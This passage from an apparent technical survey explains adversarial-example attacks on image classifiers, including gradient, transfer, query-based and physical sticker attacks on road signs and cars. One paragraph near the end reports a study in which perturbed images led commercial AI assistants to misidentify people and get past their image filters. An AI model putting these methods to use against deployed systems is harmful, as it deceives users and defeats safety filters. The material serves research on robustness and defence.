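Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the correct label y. A small change δ to x raises the loss by about Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i. If each δᵢ can be at most ε in size, the sum is largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The attack on the edge detector in the first section followed the same rule. Computing the gradient for a whole network takes one forward and one backward pass. An attacker who wants the network to predict a particular class t instead computes the gradient with t as the label and subtracts ε times its sign from the image.

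The best-known example is a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet classified correctly with a confidence (softmax probability) of 57.7%. After one sign step with ε = 0.007, it classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same. On GoogLeNet's internal scale for pixel values, 0.007 corresponds to about one brightness level in the image file. The panda is a single picture chosen for illustration, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

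Goodfellow and colleagues explain how such a small change can matter by considering a linear classifier, whose score is a sum of weights times pixel values. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 1/255. The sign step raises the pixel values with positive weights and lowers the others, so every value pushes the score the same way:

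150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9

If the attacker instead chooses the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size, so the score moves by roughly

√150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 0.015

Random noise changes the score 388 times less than the sign step does. Suppose the probability of the correct class is 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is the score, and the clean image scores 2.94, a probability of 95%. The sign step lowers the score to −2.96 and the probability to about 5%, while random noise leaves the probability at 95%. If each of n inputs changes by ε and the weights have typical size m, the worst change in the score grows as εmn, and the change from random noise grows only as about εm√n. Larger images are therefore easier to attack, as long as the weights don't shrink to compensate. Researchers still disagree about how far this argument explains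 the behaviour of deep networks.

For a linear classifier, the sign step is the worst possible change within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25. With the same budget, a network built from maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST images with an average confidence of 97.6%. A convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of altered CIFAR-10 images with ε = 0.1, on a scale where the pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5.

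These budgets are large. A change of 0.25 on MNIST is a quarter of the range from black to white and is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this size by arguing that MNIST pixels encode little more than "ink" or "no ink", and that people can still read the digits easily.

On ImageNet, increasing the step sixteenfold, from 2 to 32 brightness levels, made this attack surprisingly little stronger. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports top-1 error between 63% and 69% across that range. The effect was probably small because the gradient at the original image is a poor predictor of how the loss changes further away.

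### Projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take a small step, compute the gradient again and repeat. Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio did this in 2016. Aleksander Madry and colleagues added a random starting point in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) and made the result, projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual attack in robustness research. In the ℓ∞ norm it works as follows:

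1. Start from x plus a random change of at most ε in each pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the image back into the allowed set, by returning any value that has moved more than ε from its original to the limit, and any value outside the range 0 to 1 to that range.
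5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. If the network still answers correctly, start again from another random point.

Steps 2 to 4 together give

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y)))

where Π is the projection. Take a pixel with an original value of 120 and a budget of 8 levels. If it has reached 127 and the next step adds 2, the projection brings it back from 129 to 128. The name says "descent" although the attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.

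A small invented example shows why several steps can beat one. Let u and v be the changes to two pixel values, each limited to 1, and let the loss change by

u + v − 3·max(0, v − 0.4)

The last term behaves like a ReLU unit that switches on when v passes 0.4. At the start both derivatives are positive, so one full step goes to u = 1, v = 1 and raises the loss by only 0.2. With steps of 0.25, the attacker finds after the second step that raising v now lowers the loss, and starts reducing v instead.

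| Step | u | v | Rise in loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.2 |

The best possible value is 1.4. A deep network has many thousands of such units, and they switch on and off as the image changes.

Madry's group compared a single step along the sign of the gradient with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps, on a wide ResNet trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. Both attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The network's accuracy was 95.2% on clean images, 32.7% under the single-step attack and 3.5% under PGD.

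The random start matters because the gradient at a clean image can be unusually uninformative and different starting points lead to different adversarial examples. When Madry's group ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around a handful of images, the runs ended in different places but at similar values of the loss. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would find little that PGD misses. The evidence falls short of proof because all the runs used the same kind of step.

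### DeepFool and the nearest boundary

PGD searches for the most damaging change an attacker can make within a fixed budget. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) returned to the earlier problem of finding the smallest change that alters the label. Its method minimises the distance to the nearest decision boundary, the set of images where the network is undecided between two classes.

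With two classes and a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, the boundary is where f(x) = 0, and the shortest way there is a straight line along w:

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

The shortest change that moves an image x to the boundary has length |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. In the linear example above, ‖w‖₂ is about 3.88, so an image with a score of 2.94 lies 0.76 from the boundary. Spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, that is a change of about half a brightness level in each.

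For a network with many classes, DeepFool treats the logits as linear around the current image. It calculates the distance to the boundary with every other class, moves the image to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. It then increases the total change by 2% to make sure that the image crosses the boundary. This usually took fewer than three rounds. The attacker can't choose the new class, and the change may not be the smallest possible, because each round considers only the boundary that looks nearest at that moment.

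Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the ℓ2 length of each change by that of the image. DeepFool's average was 0.0019 on GoogLeNet, about a fifth of one percent, and 0.0027 on CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The sign method's figures were 0.047 and 0.035. This comparison exaggerates DeepFool's advantage, because the sign method had to use a single ε large enough to fool the network on 90% of all images, so it changed the easy ones much more than necessary. The sign method is also poorly suited to the ℓ2 norm. When the group compared the two methods in the ℓ∞ norm on smaller networks, DeepFool's changes were only two to three times smaller.

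DeepFool's main advantage over the L-BFGS search was speed. On a CIFAR-10 network, the two methods found perturbations of almost the same relative size, 0.023 for DeepFool and 0.024 for L-BFGS, but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop and L-BFGS took more than 50.

### The saliency-map attack and the number of pixels

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, tried to minimize the number of pixels they changed, known as the ℓ0 norm. This norm does not limit how much each chosen pixel changes, so the result looks like a clean digit with some bright specks.

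Papernot and colleagues compute the derivative of each class probability with respect to each pixel, because their attack requires each pixel's effect on every class and the gradient of a single loss doesn't provide that. A useful pixel raises the target class and lowers the sum of all the others. Few pixels do both, so the attack searches for pairs that do so together. In their example, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes, and fails because the 0.1 is positive. A second pixel has −0.5 and −6, and fails because the −0.5 is negative. The pair's combined derivatives are 4.5 and −5.9, so it passes.

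The attack picks the passing pair whose two effects have the largest product in absolute value. It turns both pixels fully on and recomputes all the derivatives. The attack stops when the network outputs the target class or when it has changed the maximum number of pixels allowed.

This method made a LeNet network trained on MNIST classify a digit as a chosen different digit in 97.10% of attempts. It changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784, and took less than a second per image. Choosing the best pair of pixels at each step doesn't guarantee the fewest changes overall, and later work found attacks that needed far fewer. The method is also impractical for large images, because a color image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values and about 36 billion pairs to compare at each step.

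### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed a stronger attack to test a defence called defensive distillation. Like Szegedy's group, they minimise the size of the change plus a loss, but their loss uses the logits instead of the probabilities:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(max_{i≠t} zᵢ − z_t, −κ)

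The logits z are those of the altered image x′, and t is the target class. In the first section's example, the logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck. If truck is the target, the highest other logit leads by 2, so f = 2. As the truck logit catches up, f falls to zero. With κ = 0, f then stays at zero, and the attack only reduces the size of the change. With a positive κ, the attack continues until the target leads by κ, so the network makes the mistake with more confidence.

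Cross-entropy makes the two terms harder to balance. When a network is very confident, softmax is almost flat and the gradient is tiny, so the weight c has to be enormous to change the image. Closer to the boundary, the gradient becomes about half a million times larger, and the same c gives too little weight to keeping the change small. Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions on MNIST. The attack always succeeded with cross-entropy, but it made larger changes than with the logit loss. Two losses based on differences between probabilities failed on more than half of the images when the target class was chosen at random.

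The attack keeps pixel values valid by writing each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, and searching over w. It tries 20 values of c, the multiplier on the loss, to find the smallest one that works, and runs up to 10,000 steps for each.

Carlini and Wagner also built ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions of the attack. The ℓ0 version runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time restoring the pixel that contributes least, until the attack fails. The ℓ∞ version penalises only changes above a threshold, which it keeps lowering. They tested all three versions, along with earlier attacks, on a small CIFAR-10 network with 80% clean accuracy and on Inception v3, a successor of GoogLeNet. The table gives success rates for randomly chosen target classes and the average size of the successful changes.

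| Measure of size | Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pixels changed | Saliency map | 100%, 58 | 0% |
| Pixels changed | Carlini–Wagner | 100%, 13 | 100%, 410 |
| ℓ2 | Carlini–Wagner | 100%, 0.33 | 100%, 0.96 |
| ℓ∞ | One sign step | 51%, 0.029 | 2%, 0.064 |
| ℓ∞ | Repeated sign steps | 100%, 0.014 | 99%, 0.010 |
| ℓ∞ | Carlini–Wagner | 100%, 0.013 | 100%, 0.006 |

DeepFool is missing from the comparison of targeted attacks because it can't aim for a chosen class. When any wrong class counted as success, it needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.91 on Inception v3, compared with 0.32 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. The saliency-map attack had a success rate of zero on ImageNet because its search over pairs of pixels required too much computation to run.

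In the ℓ∞ norm, repeated sign steps came close to the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 and ran about ten times faster. This helps explain why PGD became the everyday tool, while researchers used the Carlini–Wagner attack mostly to measure small ℓ2 changes. Carlini and Wagner also claim that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel value on ImageNet is enough to produce any desired label. Such a flip changes a value by one brightness level, but the average changes they report are larger, at 0.006 (about 1.5 levels) and 0.01 (about 2.6 levels) for the hardest targets.

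### One pattern for most images

All these attacks compute a new change for each image. The DeepFool group showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) that one fixed pattern can fool a network on most photographs it is added to. They start with a pattern v set to zero and go through a set of training images. Whenever v fails to change an image's label, they use DeepFool to find the smallest addition that pushes the image, with v already on it, over a boundary. They add that to v and shrink the result back to the permitted size. After several passes through the set, v changes the network's label for most images, including ones not used to build it.

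They tested the patterns on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, changing each pixel value by at most 10 brightness levels. They measured the fooling ratio, the share of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. It exceeded 90% for CaffeNet and VGG-F, a small eight-layer network, and was around 80% for the deeper VGG networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. Another survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), notes that 2,000 training images, two per class, were enough for a fooling ratio of about 50%.

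Universal patterns have about 4% of the length of the image, when both are treated as vectors of pixel values. That is some 15 to 20 times the length of the changes DeepFool tailored to each image. The patterns are still hard to see on most photographs, and many of them also work on networks other than the one they were computed from.

An attacker may not need training images. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) looks for a pattern that produces the strongest possible responses in the convolutional layers when it is the network's only input. With the same limit of 10 levels, these patterns had a fooling ratio of 81.6% on VGG-F, but only 47.1% on VGG-16 and 43.6% on VGG-19.

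### Full knowledge and control of every pixel

Each of these methods needs gradients, and computing them exactly requires a copy of the network, including its weights. An attacker making a universal pattern needs the weights only while computing it, and can then add it to pictures without further calculation. Papernot and colleagues rank attackers from those who know everything, including the training data, down to those who have only collected some inputs and outputs. They place their own attack one level below the top because it uses the architecture and weights but not the training data. Carlini and Wagner call the assumption of complete access realistic because an attacker who can only query a network may be able to train a substitute and attack that.

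The attacker must also be able to set every number that enters the network. Even an image file limits this slightly, because it stores brightness in whole levels. The half-level change in the DeepFool example would be rounded to either zero or a full level. Carlini and Wagner round their images and, where this spoils the attack, change one pixel value at a time until it works again. A person who holds a printed picture up to a camera can't make such corrections, because the printer, lighting, angle and lens all alter the pixel values before the network receives them.

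## Attacks without gradients and on real objects, 2016–2026

An attacker who lacks a network's weights can compute a perturbation on a different network and hope it also works on the target, estimate gradients from the scores the target returns, or search using only the predicted labels. These methods still assume that the attacker controls every pixel value in the image, which isn't true of someone who puts a sticker on a road sign.

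### Transfer from a substitute

Transfer is the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used it to attack a network without its weights or its training data. The attacker collects a few images, asks the target network to label them, and trains a substitute on the answers. A hundred images are not enough for this, and adding random noise images didn't help, so the attacker makes new images from the old ones:

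x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_y(x))

Here y is the target's label for x, F_y is the substitute's output for that class, and λ is a step size. The step moves the image in a direction that changes the substitute's output quickly, where another label from the target is most informative. The target labels the new images, the attacker retrains the substitute, and the cycle repeats. Each round doubles the collection, so six rounds turn 100 images into 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400. The attacker then applies the fast gradient sign method to the substitute and submits the results to the target.

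Papernot and colleagues tried this on MetaMind, an online service that trained a digit classifier from MNIST images they uploaded. They started training their substitute with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad. The substitute classified only 67% of MNIST test digits correctly, yet MetaMind's network misclassified 78.72% of the digits they altered to fool the substitute. Starting from 150 MNIST test images raised the two figures to 81.20% and 84.24%. A substitute evidently doesn't have to be accurate, as long as its decision boundaries lie near the target's. With a target trained locally, the substitute's architecture had little effect on the attack's success, and removing all the convolutional layers caused the largest drop.

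These conditions were easy for an attacker. The perturbation budget was ε = 0.3, and changes of that size are plainly visible on a digit. Similar attacks on models hosted by Amazon and Google succeeded 96.19% and 88.94% of the time. In all three cases, though, the researchers had created the target model in their own account. They showed that the services' training methods gave no protection, but they did not attack a product that anyone relied on.

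Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tried the harder case of photographs. They altered 100 ImageNet images to fool one of five networks (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and tested them on the other four. Untargeted attacks transferred well, and the other networks classified only 5% to 39% of the altered images correctly, depending on the pair. Targeted attacks almost never transferred, since a second network assigned at most 4% of the images to the chosen class.

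Their remedy was to attack several networks at once. If p_i(t) is the probability that network i gives to the target class t, the attacker looks for an image that minimises

−log(Σ α_i p_i(t))

where the weights α_i add up to 1. With equal weights, this maximises the average probability of the target class. Liu and colleagues optimised images against four networks and tested them on the fifth. The share that landed in the chosen class was 11% for GoogLeNet, 24% for VGG-16 and 38% to 46% for the ResNets. Untargeted images made the same way left the fifth network with an accuracy of at most 6%. A change that works on four networks probably relies less on the quirks of any one of them.

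Adversarial images needed large changes to transfer to other networks. The typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel value was about 23 brightness levels for a single network and 30 for the targeted ensemble attack, while the usual limit on small images is 8 levels for any one value. Changes of under two levels fooled the network they were made for but did not transfer well.

Liu and colleagues also submitted images to Clarifai, a commercial labelling service with an unknown architecture and its own set of labels. Of the targeted images made with four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to their real content, and 18% received labels close to the target. For images made with VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers judged the labels by eye, so the percentages are approximate.

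### Searching with scores

If a service returns its class probabilities, an attacker can measure the gradient instead of borrowing one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, nudged one pixel value at a time up and down by a tiny amount h and compared the results:

∂f/∂x_i ≈ [f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)] / 2h

where f is the attack's loss and e_i is an image that is 1 at pixel value i and 0 everywhere else. Each estimate takes two queries. Inception v3 has 268,203 input values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and a repeated attack such as PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

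ZOO saves queries by estimating the gradient for only 128 values per round. It also searches for a coarse 32 × 32 pattern and enlarges it to the size of the image, which cuts the number of values to adjust from 268,203 to 3,072. With at most 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries per image, it fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 photographs. Its average ℓ2 change was 1.20, about three times that of the Carlini–Wagner attack with full access to the model. Targeted attacks took far more queries. In one deliberately difficult case, ZOO needed 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries, to get a bagel classified as a grand piano.

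*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) introduced a way to estimate the gradient with fewer queries. The method shifts the whole image slightly in random directions and weights each direction by how the score changes. The paper combined these estimates with PGD and reported the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision. That service returned scores for at most ten classes, and Google did not explain what the scores meant.

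The Square Attack dispenses with gradient estimates altogether. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use random search, which proposes a change, keeps it if the loss improves and discards it otherwise. In the ℓ∞ version:

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image, each colour channel of each stripe shifted by either +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position, and set the change in each of its colour channels to +ε or −ε throughout.
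3. Query the network. Keep the square if the correct class's lead over the best other class has shrunk.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

If the first squares cover 5% of a 224 × 224 image, they are 50 pixels wide, and they shrink to 35 pixels when the area halves. Almost every pixel value stays at the maximum allowed change throughout the attack, so no query tests a small change. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because of how convolution works. When a kernel lies inside a square, the change is the same at every position it covers, so a kernel with mostly positive weights adds the changes up. An edge-detecting kernel responds at the square's border.

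On ImageNet, with changes to each pixel value limited to ε = 0.05 (about 13 brightness levels), successful runs of Square Attack took an average of 197 queries on Inception v3 and 73 on ResNet-50. The best previous method needed 1.8 to 3 times as many, depending on the network. Square Attack also works on defences that hide useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples, which is why it later became one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a standard test of defences.

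### Searching with labels alone

When a service returns only its top label, an attacker can't tell whether a small change to the image helped until the label changes. The Boundary Attack, introduced by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore starts with an image that the network already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original photograph. Each step moves the image a short random distance sideways, keeping the same distance from the original, and then a little closer. The attack keeps the step if the network still misclassifies the image. It adjusts the size of the sideways moves so that about half of them stay on the misclassified side of the boundary, which indicates that the boundary is nearly flat at that scale.

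The Boundary Attack's final changes to an image are about as small as those of attacks with full access to the model. On ResNet-50, the median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini–Wagner. But the attack needs many queries because a rejected step provides little information.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, found a way to use the rejected steps. Their attack first does a binary search along the line between the original photograph and a misclassified image, halving the interval until it has a point x very close to the boundary. It then adds small random changes u_b of equal length and records φ = 1 when the network answers wrongly and φ = −1 when it answers correctly. The average

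(1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

points roughly along the gradient, because changes towards the wrong side count positively and changes towards the right side count negatively. The attack jumps in that direction, returns to the boundary with another binary search, and repeats. B starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the number of rounds, since the later estimates have to be more precise.

The table compares the two attacks on a ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet photographs. It shows the typical change per pixel value, in brightness levels, converted from the median ℓ2 distances reported by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright.

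| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Boundary Attack, any wrong class | 24.2 | 21.0 | 1.8 |
| HopSkipJump, any wrong class | 6.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Boundary Attack, chosen class | 57.5 | 54.5 | 26.9 |
| HopSkipJump, chosen class | 47.3 | 25.5 | 7.2 |

HopSkipJump does better with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack does with 20,000. It still uses some of its queries to find the boundary precisely. *ADBA* (2024) avoids many of these by comparing two directions at the same distance from the original image. If only one of the two resulting images fools the network, its direction is better, and the attacker doesn't need to know exactly where either direction crosses the boundary.

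When Chen, Jordan and Wainwright wrote their HopSkipJump paper, Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests per minute. At that rate, ZOO's 384,000 queries would take three and a half hours, HopSkipJump's 5,000 under three minutes, and the Square Attack's average of 197 about seven seconds. These figures come from different networks, norms and budgets, so only the large differences between them are meaningful. The 6,400 queries for a substitute model are needed only once, after which the attacker can alter any number of images. Speed limits alone are therefore a weak defence, though a service could easily notice thousands of nearly identical images from one account.

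### From files to printed objects

A printer can't reproduce every colour of an adversarial image, and lighting shifts its brightness unevenly. Viewing an object at an angle squeezes its pattern, and a camera adds noise and blur. Distance especially damages fine patterns. If a perturbation raises and lowers neighbouring pixels by 8 levels in a checkerboard, then from twice as far away each camera pixel averages a 2 × 2 block, and the changes cancel exactly.

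Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio made the first test on real objects in 2016. They printed clean and adversarial ImageNet photographs, photographed the prints with a phone, cropped the results automatically and gave them to Inception v3. With a single sign step of 16 brightness levels, the network classified about 36% of the adversarial images correctly, both as files and as photographs of prints, compared with about 80% of the clean prints. A repeated attack that aimed for the least likely class reduced accuracy to about 1% on files but only to 60% on photographs of prints, because printing destroys much of the fine tuning that repeated steps produce.

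Mahmood Sharif and colleagues (2016) restricted the change to spectacle frames, which cover about 6.5% of the pixels in a face image. They optimised the colours of the frames over several photographs of the wearer, so that the pattern would not depend on one pose. Their loss function also penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which a camera tends to blur, and colours that a printer can't produce. They printed the frames on ordinary glossy paper and attached them to real glasses.

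The researchers attacked face recognition networks to which they had full access. Three of them wore the frames, and nearly all attempts to avoid recognition succeeded. Impersonating a chosen person was less reliable. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of his photographs, and another as the actor Clive Owen in only 16%. The researchers took the photographs in a room without outside windows, which kept the lighting steady.

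### The dispute over moving cameras

In July 2017 Jiajun Lu and colleagues argued that adversarial road signs posed little danger to self-driving cars. They printed altered stop signs and filmed them while approaching. A sign might fool a detector at one distance and angle, but the detector recognised it correctly at most others, and a moving car photographs the same sign many times.

Their signs used perturbations that earlier methods had computed for a single fixed picture. Within days, Anish Athalye and colleagues answered with a method that optimises over many views at once, called expectation over transformation:

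minimise over δ: E_{v∼V}[ L(v(x + δ), t) ], subject to E_{v∼V}[ d(v(x + δ), v(x)) ] ≤ ε

V is a set of simulated views, each of which may rotate, shrink, brighten or blur the object x. L is the loss for the target class t, and E is the average over views drawn at random. The budget limits the average distance d between the altered and unaltered object as they appear in a view. Each step of the attack draws a handful of views, computes the gradient for each and averages them, so the simulation has to be differentiable.

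The edge detector from the first section, with weights −1 0 1, shows what the averaging does. In a row of five pixels, the detector covers pixels 1 to 3 in view A and, after the camera moves, pixels 3 to 5 in view B. To lower the response in view A alone, an attacker raises pixel 1 by ε and lowers pixel 3 by ε, which reduces it by 2ε. In view B the same change raises the response by ε, because pixel 3 now has the weight −1. The best change for the average raises pixel 1 by ε, lowers pixel 5 by ε and leaves pixel 3 unchanged, which reduces the response by ε in both views. An attack that tolerates movement is therefore weaker in a given view than one designed for that view alone, and physical attacks usually compensate with larger, more visible changes.

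Athalye's group applied the method to a 3D-printed turtle, optimising the colours on its shell so that Inception v3 would classify it as a rifle. In 100 photographs from various angles, the network classified it as a rifle 82 times, as another wrong class 16 times, and as a turtle twice. The group also made a baseball with espresso as the target class, which the network classified as espresso in 59% of photographs and as a baseball in 10%. The attackers had the network's weights, but these results disprove the claim that changing the viewpoint always defeats an attack.

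Kevin Eykholt and colleagues (2018) optimised a perturbation for a stop sign using real photographs taken at different distances and angles, as well as simulated changes. They confined it to rectangles that looked like ordinary vandalism. When they applied it to a real stop sign as black and white stickers, a classifier for American signs classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in every still photograph, taken from 5 to 40 feet away, and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. Against a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, the stickers succeeded in 80% of stills and 87.5% of the frames tested.

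The researchers had trained both small classifiers themselves, and they cropped the sign from each picture before classifying it. Lu's group objected that a car must also find the sign, and reported that two standard object detectors still detected Eykholt's altered signs. Lu's finding held for those signs, but Eykholt's group then designed new posters and stickers to attack a detector directly. These made YOLOv2 miss the stop sign in over 85% of frames in a laboratory. Outdoors, the poster worked in 72.5% of frames and the stickers in 63.5%.

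Tom Brown and colleagues (2017) designed an attack that does not require knowledge of the scene. Their adversarial patch is a round, brightly coloured sticker, optimised with expectation over transformation across many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations. The attack limits the patch's area but not how much it changes the pixels it covers, so the patch can look like anything. In one demonstration, placing the patch on a table beside a banana changed VGG-16's classification from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%. In simulations with random positions, larger patches succeeded more often, and those covering about a tenth of the picture usually fooled the networks they were optimised on. People would notice the sticker but have no reason to associate it with a toaster.

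### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes an attack on a commercial car's sign recognition system, carried out without knowledge of the network it used. The researchers claim this was the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, and say the signs worked consistently in real driving. They tested only one system, so the result can't show how common the weakness is.

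Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years and reproduced the three published sticker attacks that had transferred between networks in physical tests. All three attacks were designed to make a sign go undetected, and the team computed stickers for each on two different substitute detectors. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limit signs and one both, which gave five pairs of car and sign and 30 combinations of pair, attack and detector. They tested each combination in three drives at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, in afternoon sunshine.

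The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both involving a stop sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Those laboratory results also didn't predict which attack would do best. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

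Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to memory. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. Laboratory studies usually report the share of video frames in which the network misses the sign, but a car with such a memory needs to detect it only once. If a hiding attack works at each of n separate moments with probability q, and the moments are independent, it defeats the whole system with probability

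qⁿ

With q = 0.9 and n = 20, that is only 12%. An attack that makes a nonexistent sign appear needs only one false detection, so even with q = 0.1, its chance over 20 moments is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Neighbouring frames look alike, so real moments are not independent, but the direction of the effect is the same. When the group recalculated published results with memory included, some attacks with success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the network.

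Memory can't fully explain the failures, though. The only car that did not keep the sign in memory resisted all six sets of stickers, and the car that was fooled twice does have a memory. The attacks probably failed partly because the manufacturers' networks differ from the public ones, and stickers made for the public ones did not transfer. The group also had to rebuild the three attacks from their descriptions because no code had been published for any of them.

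The study covers few cars, with three runs each. Its estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in America in 2023 is too high. It counts every car sold by five brands, one of which the group didn't test, and assumes that all of a brand's models use the same system.

### What real attackers do

Evidence that anyone has used these methods for crime is scarce. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry argued this in a position paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2023). According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese's group could not identify an attacker who had computed gradients to craft a real attack.

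In one case, Apruzzese's group studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that imitate a bank or a shop to collect passwords. Part of the detector classifies images of the page, and the detector passes doubtful pages to human analysts. Among 4,600 doubtful pages, the group identified 100 adversarial examples, according to the 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. The criminals had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none appeared to have used an optimisation method.

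The taxonomy's other main example is face recognition. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, many by people trying to claim US unemployment benefits fraudulently. They wore masks, presented deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else. A man also used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The taxonomy classes these as evasion attacks, but they have little in common with a perturbation of 8 brightness levels.

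The situation is similar for computer networks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intruders, still cites Apruzzese's group to say that no gradient-based intrusion has been confirmed. It notes that intruders don't have the detector's weights and usually can't query it, and that changing the traffic without that access is easier.

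The absence of known cases is only limited evidence that attackers don't use imperceptible changes, because companies rarely publish attacks on their own systems and a successful change might never be noticed. Still, criminals have a reason to prefer crude methods, which take no expertise and often work. An imperceptible change is worth the extra effort mainly when a person will also see the image and must not become suspicious.

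*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI assistants have made this situation common. People ask an assistant whether a news photograph is real, or which of several pictured products to buy, and assume that it is judging the picture on their screen. Using essentially the ensemble attack of 2016, the researchers ran PGD on publicly available networks that match images with captions, then submitted the altered images to commercial assistants, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make an assistant misidentify a person or accept an image its filters should reject, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. An attacker who uploads a file controls every pixel value, which the stickers on Wang's road signs did not allow, and can test several versions in private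 before posting one.

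## Failed defences and how testing improved, 2015–2026

A defence can fail without its designers noticing. When an attack finds no adversarial examples for a defended network, either the network is robust or the attack has stopped working, and measured robust accuracy is high in both cases. Many defences proposed after 2015 only disabled the attack, so much of the field's effort went into better tests.

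### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to compress networks. A small network learns to reproduce the probabilities of a large one, which contain more information than bare labels. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a defence by giving both networks the same design. Their softmax function has a temperature T:

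p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

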